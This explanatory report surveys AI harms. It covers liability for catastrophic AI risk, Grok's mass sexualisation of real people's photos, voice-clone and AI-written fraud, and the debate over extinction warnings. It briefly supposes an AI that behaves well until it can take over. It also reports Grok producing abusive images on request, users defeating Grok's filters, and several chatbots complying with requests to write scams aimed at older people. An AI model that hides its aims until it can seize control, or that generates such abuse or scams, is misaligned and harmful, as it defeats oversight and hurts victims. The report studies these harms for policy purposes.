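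Extinction is the extreme case of a harm too large for a company to pay for. Suppose a project by a company worth $1 trillion has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Even at a low value of $1 million per life, the expected loss is $800 billion. The company can lose at most its own value, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and it would have no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. Liability would not make it spend even that much, because nobody could sue after an extinction. Executives would still have reasons outside the law to avoid killing themselves and everyone else.

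The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from their models, so victims would not have to prove a defect. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill could help the victims of a disaster that cost a few billion dollars and left a large developer solvent. But victims could not collect more than the developer had, so the bill would add much less protection against the disasters that worry extinction theorists most.

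### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a company will never pay for the catastrophe itself, courts could make it pay earlier, when the same kind of failure causes a smaller harm that it can afford. They would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation, in proportion to the catastrophic risk the company had taken.

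Suppose poor containment gives a company a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage that it could never pay for. The average uncompensated loss is $50 million a year. The same poor containment also leads, about once every five years, to a minor break-in that does $2 million of damage. If the company had to pay an extra $250 million in punitive damages after each break-in, it would pay an average of $50 million a year, equal to the risk it was imposing on everyone else, and better containment would be worth paying for.

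The amount depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the true chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000, the right amount would be $25 million, and if it were one in 100, it would be $2.5 billion. A jury would have to choose between expert witnesses from a field whose estimates of extinction risk have been inconsistent with one another. Weil's supporters can answer that charging nothing treats the risk as zero, which is almost certainly too low.

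American law is another obstacle to Weil's proposal. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. The award in the example is 125 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes considered potential as well as actual harm, but the proposal would probably need new legislation and would still face a challenge.

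It also works only if dangerous systems cause smaller accidents first. The break-ins of 2026 suggest some do. But an AI system capable enough to behave well until it could take over would produce no near misses for a court to punish, and this is one of the scenarios that people who fear extinction take most seriously. A company might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the larger danger.

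Finally, large penalties for near misses could discourage companies from looking for them. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching its own test records. A company that expected to pay $250 million for each such discovery might not search. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep logs and let outside evaluators read them, and by setting much higher damages for incidents that companies conceal than for those they report.

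## Grok's sexualised images and the bans that followed

The EU's product liability directive does little for a woman whose photograph a stranger has turned into a sexual picture, because it does not compensate people for a breach of privacy alone. Legislators have instead set penalties for people who make or share such pictures and deadlines for platforms to remove them. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned software for making them.

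Specialist websites had for years offered nudification, the use of AI to turn a picture of a real person into a naked or sexual one. Around New Year 2026, anyone on the social network X became able to do something close to this with Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, Elon Musk's company xAI.

### How the images spread

A user could reply to somebody's photo, mention Grok's account and ask it to put the person in a bikini. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly, under the original. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the photo-editing feature to 29 December 2025. Requests rose sharply two days later, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

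| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X offers users a feature for altering photos |
| 31 December | Musk posts his bikini picture and requests surge |
| 8 or 9 January 2026 | X limits Grok's image-making to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation into X |
| 14 January | X says it will stop Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing |
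| 6 February | Making an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent becomes a crime in Britain |
| 29 April | Britain's Crime and Policing Act becomes law |
| 19 May | American platforms' 48-hour removal duty begins |
| 27 July | The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 December | The EU's ban on nudification systems begins to apply |

The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigating.

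The January restrictions covered only Grok's account on X. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also mentions reports that the app was still undressing real people in images.

### Estimates of the number of images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly over 11 days, and classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). CCDH classified 12,995 of the images as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled up to the full set, that gives about 3 million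 sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the same results.

With a random sample of this size, the larger figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million, so chance alone could not have distorted it much. The interval for images of children is proportionally much wider, about 19,000 to 28,000, because that estimate is based on only 101 pictures.

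Classification is a bigger source of doubt. CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in liquid meant to look sexual. Musk's picture of himself would count. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* adds that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, so the 3 million can't all be cases of abuse.

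The New York Times got a lower figure than CCDH by a similar method. It ran two AI models on 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH also counted men and children, which explains part of the gap.

A third analysis casts some doubt on the figure for children. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. But a manual check of those who looked 18 or younger found only 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. At that rate, there would be about 7,000 such images in the 4.6 million. Bouchaud's sample mostly predates the surge, and age is hard to judge from a picture,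 so neither figure is clearly wrong. The true number could be from several thousand to nearly 30,000.

CCDH might have wanted a large number, because Musk had sued it in 2023 over its earlier research on X and it was still fighting his appeal in January 2026. But the other two analyses give good reason to accept its overall picture, since both found that around half of what Grok was posting showed sexualised or scantily dressed people.

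### What happened to the people in the pictures

Bouchaud identified public figures in only 6% of the images. Some teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with an innocent request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then asked for sexual versions, which Grok also produced.

On 5 January, a woman wrote publicly to a chatbot under a sexualised image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission". Her followers could see the picture. heise's *Analyses* describes a student whom Grok digitally undressed in a selfie. The image was still online days later.

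Trying to get such a picture removed can add to a victim's distress. Hanna Basha, a lawyer who has represented a victim of intimate-image abuse, said that the harm grows with every hour an image stays online and that many victims cannot find where to report it, according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*.

### Why it spread so fast

Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted more than ten times that many images in an average day, though videos take more work to make than still images. The underlying technology was not new, but Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, said earlier tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

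Each of those advantages removed a step that users of specialist sites face. They have to find the site, copy a victim's photo to it, often pay, and then find an audience. On X, the photo and the audience were already there, and editing was free until 8 January. Every result also showed onlookers what Grok would do and how to ask for it. In Bouchaud's sample, more than 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all under someone else's post, though many were ordinary questions.

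The number of images fell significantly after X limited the feature to paying users. This suggests the price deterred some users, but paying users are also easier to identify, and the craze might have partly faded anyway.

### User, developer and platform

X blamed its users, and its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The users chose their victims and typed the requests, so this was misuse as Bengio and colleagues define it. It was not a malfunction, because Grok gave users what they asked for.

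Punishing users would have been slow, however, because there were so many of them. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 people. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* recommends that platforms monitor their heaviest users, particularly those who repeatedly make sexualised requests. That would help against the worst offenders but not against the thousands who each made a few images.

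xAI, as the developer, decided which requests Grok would carry out. The misuse was easy to foresee. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a 404 Media report from May 2025, seven months before the surge, that Grok would remove women's clothes in public. A safer design was also feasible, since X's second round of restrictions led Grok's account to ignore most requests for bikinis. Foreseeable harm and a feasible alternative are most of what a plaintiff needs to show that a design was defective.

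xAI could answer that photo editing has many innocent uses and that people will get round any filter. After the restrictions, Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and members of a Telegram channel shared ways to defeat its safeguards. But a leaky filter would still have stopped a large share of 4.4 million pictures.

X was responsible for distributing the images. It could have shown each result only to the person who asked for it, which would have prevented much of the humiliation even if Grok had made the same pictures. A platform also has to deal with tools it doesn't own. In *Sexualized images on X*, Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch writes that the problem on X goes much further than Grok, and quotes a post asking readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

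The evidence therefore supports calling the Grok case both misuse and defective design. The distinction matters in law because different rules apply to each role, even when one company fills two. Ofcom is investigating X as a platform. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act treats an AI-made picture that a user shares on a social network like any other post, but does not cover some chatbots that interact only with their own user.

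Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. It first has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply. By February it had issued no notices of contravention, according to its *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*. It was still publishing updates on the investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026).

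### Removal within 48 hours

The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, before the surge on X. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

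The act does not ban making the image or supplying the software. It covers nudity and sexual conduct, so a picture that merely puts someone in a bikini generally falls outside it. It is also unclear who "publishes" a picture that one person requests and a chatbot's account posts. The duty to remove an image starts only when a victim finds and reports it, and many people could see the image long before the removal deadline. In the nine days from 31 December, Grok posted an average of about 20,000 images an hour.

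Shorter deadlines give platforms less time to check whether a report is genuine. The act protects platforms that delete lawful material in good faith but can penalise them for leaving illegal material up, so a cautious company will tend to delete whatever anyone reports. Basha would still prefer a faster rule, and asked of Britain's similar deadline, "Why 48 hours and not 24 or even 12?"

British law goes further than American law. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares the result. Intimate images can include those of people in underwear. The Crime and Policing Act then made it an offence to make, adapt or supply nudification tools, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that this offence applies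 to individuals as well as companies.

The British act has its own 48-hour removal duty, which covers copies of an image as well as the original upload. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) describes a secure list of known abusive images that platforms could use to detect copies instantly, so a victim might have to report a picture only once. A platform that fails to act risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or having its service blocked in Britain, according to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*. Managers can also be held personally liable.

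The British government has linked its measures to Grok. It said in a press release that its criticism had led to the function's removal, but at most this was true of Grok's account on X.

### The EU's ban on the software

The EU added its ban to the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

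*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban's separate conditions for providers (the companies that put a system on the market) and deployers. A provider breaks the law if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system in order to make such material.

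A developer of a general image tool therefore has to filter requests, watch for misuse and correct reported failures, but does not have to guarantee that nobody gets round the filters. xAI would have had trouble meeting even this standard in early January if Grok was regularly producing nudity.

Much of what Grok posted would have been legal to generate, though. The regulation excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible and the person is not engaged in sexually explicit activity. Bikini pictures usually meet that description, as would many of the images in CCDH's 3 million. Legislators had a reason for the exclusion, since a wider ban could have caught swimwear advertisements and apps for trying on clothes. But the ban doesn't help a woman if a stranger posts a fake picture of her in a bikini where her colleagues can see it.

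National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The Commission has authority over AI systems built into the largest platforms, so it handles Grok on X, while national authorities handle most small apps. Victims can complain to an authority or go to court themselves. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two. A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000, which might not deter it.

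On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta, which help people find these apps, what they were doing to limit the apps' spread, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Its consultation on guidelines runs until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply with the ban before they know exactly how regulators will interpret it.

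On the same day, another duty took full effect, requiring providers of AI systems already on the EU market to mark AI-generated content as artificial in a form that computers can read. Labels help against impersonation fraud, which depends on fooling someone, but a fake nude can humiliate a person even when everyone knows it is fake.

| | US Take It Down Act | UK measures | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
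| What is illegal | Publishing intimate images without consent; failing to remove them in time | Also making them or supplying nudification tools | Selling AI systems that make them, or using AI in order to make them |
| Who must comply | People who publish; platforms | Users, toolmakers and platforms | Providers and deployers of AI systems |
| Who enforces it | Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission | Police, prosecutors and Ofcom | National authorities and the AI Office |
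| Removal deadline | 48 hours | 48 hours | None |

### Models on private computers

These laws are all hard to enforce against someone who makes pictures on a private computer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and use it without a company watching. The EU can require the developer to build in safeguards before release, but users can remove some of them, and no regulator can recall copies that people already have.

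The EU ban may not apply to private users. Stanciuc writes that it covers anyone who uses an app to make such images, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for purely personal purposes. It is uncertain how far that exception protects a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, although national criminal law may still apply. British law covers the teenager, but the police will rarely learn of a picture that nobody shares.

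People without technical skills can also get nudified images by asking others to make them, which a ban on apps does not prevent. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied nudification on the forum 4chan, where some users post requests and others fulfil them with image and video models. It found that the targets now include ordinary people as well as celebrities.

However, the trade is much smaller than the misuse on X, which is the best argument for the bans. Misuse multiplied when it became free and effortless, so removing the easiest tools could prevent most of it, even if determined people carry on. Regulators would then need to block access to the next-easiest tools as well.

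Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, doubt that European rules yet do this. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. But the search found live manipulated images of only eight. For another 22, it found pages that put their name and biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification tool.

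Such gateway pages still encourage abuse. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover them, along with misuse of open-weight models. They would also require payment companies, web hosts and app stores to check whom they serve. A small website outside the EU can ignore a European fine, but it will struggle without a way to take payments.

### The duties that the same law postponed

The Digital Omnibus banned one present-day harm but delayed protection against others. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require developers to manage risks such as bias and inaccuracy. For uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, the rules were due in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI safety components in products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

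The official reasons for the delay are that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready on time, and neither were many of the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. According to the regulation's preamble, keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly.

European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, called the Commission's wider simplification plans a major rollback of digital protections. The EU's data protection authorities supported some of the simplification but worried about the delay's effect on fundamental rights. Companies did need to know what the rules required, but governments caused some of the lateness themselves. The delay harms job applicants and borrowers, who had no part in causing it.

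For some systems the delay could last much longer than 16 months. The rules generally do not apply to a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, unless its design changes significantly. A company could start selling biased hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without having to comply.

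## Cloned voices, fake video calls and AI-written scams

Fraudsters use AI to imitate people their victims trust and to write messages tailored to each victim. In the best-known case, in early 2024, a single fake meeting cost the British engineering firm Arup about $25 million.

### The meeting at Arup

That January, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a "confidential transaction", according to Dezeen. The employee suspected phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get money or information. He then joined a video call with the finance chief and several other colleagues. They looked and sounded like people he knew, so he put his doubts aside.

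Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. The employee followed the fake finance chief's instructions and made 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million, to five local bank accounts. Business Insider, citing reports of police statements, writes that the fraudsters made the deepfakes from publicly available video and audio, and that the employee discovered the fraud about a week later, when he contacted headquarters. The police received a report of the fraud on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The police had made no arrests by May, when Fortune (2024) and other outlets named Arup as the victim.

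Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. It also said that nobody had compromised its internal systems, according to the University of Hong Kong's *UK engineering firm Arup falls victim to £20m deepfake scam*. Better software security would therefore have made no difference, but a call to headquarters before the first transfer would probably have exposed the fraud.

### A daughter's voice on the phone

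One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like her daughter sobbing and apologising. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes how Del Mastro followed the man's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. Her daughter did not appear at the grocery store where the man had promised to release her, so Del Mastro phoned her and found that she had been at work all day.

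Arshad attributes the voice to AI but cites no analysis of the call. Del Mastro was sure she heard her daughter, but criminals were staging fake kidnappings long before voice cloning, and a frightened parent can mistake a stranger's sobs for a child's. In *Ontario man loses $6,000 after falling victim to an emergency scam*, Foran (2026) reports a similar case in which a man said the caller sounded exactly like his son. The fraudsters may well have used AI in both cases, but it is hard to know unless somebody recorded the call or the police catch the caller.

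### What AI changes

Researching individual scam targets used to be expensive. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues timed themselves looking up four people online and writing each a tailored email. They needed about 34 minutes per person. Their AI tool did the same work for about four cents.

In their economic model, 54% of recipients click on a link, 2.35% of those clicks lead to a payment, and the average payment is $136, so each email brings in about $1.70. Someone who spends half an hour on each email earns about $3.50 an hour, less than the model's figure for the average Russian wage. With AI, nearly all of the $1.70 is profit, so fraudsters can now afford to research everyone, not only rich targets.

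Heiding and colleagues say AI could raise phishing profits up to 50 times. Their model is stronger evidence that profits would rise than it is for the size of the increase. They had no credible conversion rate for crime, so they used 2.35%, a figure from legitimate online marketing. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

AI also lets a gang write fluent messages in a language none of its members speak, so clumsy grammar is no longer a reliable warning sign. AI can keep up a friendly conversation for weeks before asking for money. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists who found that criminals in Southeast Asia had abducted people and forced them to use language models to run scams. In these operations, AI seems to have made forced workers more productive instead of replacing them.

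Imitating a particular person's voice once took a skilled mimic, but now it takes a short recording, which many people have already posted on social media. The security company McAfee says three seconds of speech were enough to make a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker, though McAfee sells protection against scams, and a match score does not show how many people the clone would fool. Cloning is also cheap. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), the man who made the recording was paid $150 and used a service that cost as little as $5 a month.

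### Two phishing experiments

Heiding and colleagues also tested their AI tool on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know that the researchers would send them phishing emails and track their clicks. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups.

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email, slightly adapted | 12% |
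| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

The AI emails clearly beat the ordinary one. It is less certain that they matched the experts' email, because each group had only about 25 people. A 95% confidence interval for the AI emails' click rate runs from roughly 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, offering students a place on a research project, while the AI tool wrote a separate email for each person. The experts might have done better by spending half an hour on each target, but few criminals would find that worthwhile.

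The high click rates probably overstate the danger to the public. Participants had told the researchers their university and field of study, which helped the tool find the right person, and they were expecting emails related to their background. A click is also only the first step in most frauds. On the other hand, 41 participants showed no sign of activity in the week after the emails were sent, so some may never have seen theirs.

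In the 2025 study, Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. The researchers call them "compromised", though none lost anything. No comparison group received emails written by people, so the study cannot show whether AI made the emails more effective. It does show that emails from widely available chatbots can fool some older people, even ones who know they are in a study about email.

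The older volunteers got emails from templates, such as an offer of free coffee, instead of messages about their own work. Tailoring could explain much of the gap between 11% and 54%, so the gap does not show that older people are harder to fool than students.

Heiding and Lermen also asked six leading models to write scam messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 were the least willing to help, and each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more categories. Developers could train the models to refuse more often, but a fraudulent email can be identical to an honest one, so a model that refused to write any message from a grandchild asking for money would also refuse real grandchildren.

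### Whether listeners can detect a clone

People may not notice that a cloned voice is artificial, or they may believe it belongs to someone they know. Barrington and colleagues tested for both errors with clones of 220 people's voices. One group of 300 listeners heard single recordings and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

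Another 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. They did not know that some voices were artificial. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of that speaker's voice, they thought it was the same person about 80% of the time.

Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, found a lower figure in a larger experiment with 1,290 listeners and recordings of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59% of responses. They did so 69% of the time when both recordings were real and came from the same speaker, so the clones were almost as convincing as another genuine recording. For two different speakers with similar backgrounds, the figure was 26%.

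Neither experiment reproduced Del Mastro's situation. Listeners could not name the speaker in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials. Tang and Groh cite earlier research that found people are better at matching voices they know, so a mother should do better than these listeners. But she has to judge a crying voice over the phone while a man shouts orders at her. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study judged longer recordings more accurately, and Del Mastro heard only a few sentences before the caller cut the voice off.

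A smaller experiment came closer to a real scam call. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 clips of fraudulent calls to 22 people, who correctly identified the voice as human or AI only 37.5% of the time. They did worse than guessing partly because they mistook most of the human clips for AI. The human speakers were reading scripts with every "um" written in, which may have made them sound artificial. With so few voices and listeners, the exact score means little. The AI voices were also generic, so the experiment did not test imitations of a relative's voice.

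Other research also finds that voice clones sound realistic. Some studies had found that people judge artificial faces to be more human than real ones, but *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect for voices. Teaching people what to listen for helps only modestly, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

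### Loss figures and their limits

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains the most detailed official figures. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime, received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of those complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | Total losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
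|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails and payment requests | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Most of the AI-related losses came from fake investments, which fraudsters promote with deepfakes of celebrities and long AI-written conversations. "Distress" scams like the call Del Mastro received, in which a loved one seems to be in trouble, account for a much smaller share. The FBI puts losses to them at just over $5 million, a fifth of what Arup lost in one fraud.

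The AI-related figures depend on what victims noticed and chose to report. If listeners miss about four in ten clones when they are looking for them, victims who aren't looking will miss more. They are even less likely to know that a fraudster used AI to translate a message or research their job. The figures can also include scams that didn't use AI, because someone who has read about voice cloning may mistake a human impersonator for a clone.

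Losses to AI-related investment fraud were $632 million, while losses to all investment fraud exceeded $8 billion. The FBI argues from this gap that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the figures, because the gap would also exist if most investment frauds did not use AI.

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) avoids one of these problems by including people who never complained to the authorities. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults and estimated that scams cost individuals about $68 billion in 2025. Victims reported only 13% of the scams to federal agencies. As far as the respondents knew, 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake.

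Multiplying $68 billion by 12% is a sound way to estimate AI-assisted fraud only if AI scams cost as much on average as other scams. The result would be about $8 billion, nine times the FBI's figure. The $68 billion is also uncertain because it is based on roughly 300 people who said they had been scammed, and a few large losses have a big effect on it. The median loss was $500 and the average was $5,578. Banks, phone companies and Meta helped to fund the survey, and all have an interest in who is blamed for fraud, although Gallup says the findings are its own.

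UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, counted £1.17 billion lost to payment fraud in 2024. That total also does not show how much involved AI, because UK Finance mainly sorts losses by how the money moved and how the criminal deceived the victim.

Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would not measure how much AI adds to fraud, because some of the victims would have lost money to fraud without it. Trends in losses do not show this either. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that period. The FBI introduced its AI-related category in 2025, so it has no trend yet.

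Consultancies' forecasts usually extend such totals into the future and add an assumption about AI. Deloitte, for example, predicted in 2024 that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. Losses have grown quickly since then, but they were already growing quickly before, so reaching $40 billion would not show that AI was the reason. Consultancies also sell advice on preventing fraud, which gives them a financial interest in frightening forecasts.

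### Who should bear the cost of prevention

Nearly every remedy for AI-assisted fraud costs somebody money or causes inconvenience. Victims now bear most of the losses from fraud. They recovered nothing in two-thirds of the scams in Gallup's survey.

| Remedy | Who mainly pays | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code words and call-backs | Families and employers | Would probably have stopped both frauds described above; few formal tests |
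| Refunds for victims | Banks | In force in Britain; effect on the amount of fraud unclear |
| Caller authentication | Phone companies | In use in the United States; checks numbers, not voices |
| Consent checks for voice cloning | Cloning services | Some services have them; effect on fraud unknown |
| AI filters for email | Email providers | Promising laboratory results |
| Labels on AI-generated audio | AI developers | Little evidence about phone fraud |

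Code words and call-backs are the cheapest defenses. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voices and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that relatives should agree on a secret word. A company can require staff to confirm large payments by calling a number they already have. Both methods work no matter how good the imitation is, but they depend on people remembering them in a panic. Del Mastro's caller kept her on the phone and told her not to speak, which made it harder for her to check.

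Call-backs protect a bank's customers only if the bank also has a reliable way to identify them. Some banks use a customer's voice as a password, and Tang and Groh warn that conventional voice-recognition systems would probably accept a cloned voice. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) also argues that a voice can sound convincingly like someone without coming from that person.

Refund rules move the loss from victims to banks. American banks generally have to refund payments that a thief makes, but not payments that a customer is tricked into making. Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most customers who are tricked in this way, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. Arup lost far too much to benefit from such a rule. The British rule also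 covers only domestic payments, so it would not have helped with a transfer to Mexico.

Banks that expect to pay for fraud also have more reason to stop suspicious payments. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked on a link in Heiding and Lermen's study said he had recently escaped a real scam because his bank declined the transaction. But banks will also delay some legitimate payments.

Phone companies could block more fraudulent calls. In the United States they generally have to attach a digital signature that helps verify the caller's number, and Lingo Telecom was fined $1 million for transmitting the fake Biden calls. Signatures make it harder for scammers to fake a bank's number, but they would not have helped Del Mastro, who answered a call from a number she did not know.

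Voice-cloning services could require proof that the speaker agrees. In March 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports tested six of them, and four let its researchers clone a voice from public recordings once they ticked a box saying they had the right to. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had made this harder, so stronger checks are feasible. Such checks would inconvenience some honest users, and determined criminals could switch to software that runs on their own computers.

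Email filters have had the most direct test. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to show that such a filter is practical. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in 50 would still have a roughly 70% chance of passing a test that small without a mistake, but an office worker who gets 100 legitimate emails a day would lose about two of them.

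Labels are probably the weakest protection against scam calls that use cloned voices. A person cannot hear the machine-readable marks that the EU requires, so the phone or the network would have to check for them. A missing mark would also prove little, because criminals can choose software that does not add one.

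## Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Most protections against fraud, nudification and other present harms need public attention, money or new laws. Since 2023 critics have argued that warnings about extinction draw all three away from these harms. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking the debate over regulation. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, said that October that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention.

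Extinction warnings could crowd out present harms among ordinary people, among lawmakers, or among the newsrooms, foundations and researchers that choose which problems to work on. Evidence about one group is weak evidence about the others. For example, after an article on extinction, a reader may worry about deepfakes as much as before, while a foundation may move its grants away from present harms.

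People can also mistake a falling share of coverage for crowding out. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 articles about AI in 2022, 60 of them on present harms, and 500 in 2023, 150 of them on present harms. The share on present harms fell from 60% to 30%, but the number rose by 90. Extinction warnings crowded out coverage of present harms only if the newspaper would have run more than 150 such articles without them.

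### What headlines did to 10,800 readers

The best evidence about individuals comes from three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025).

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

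Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

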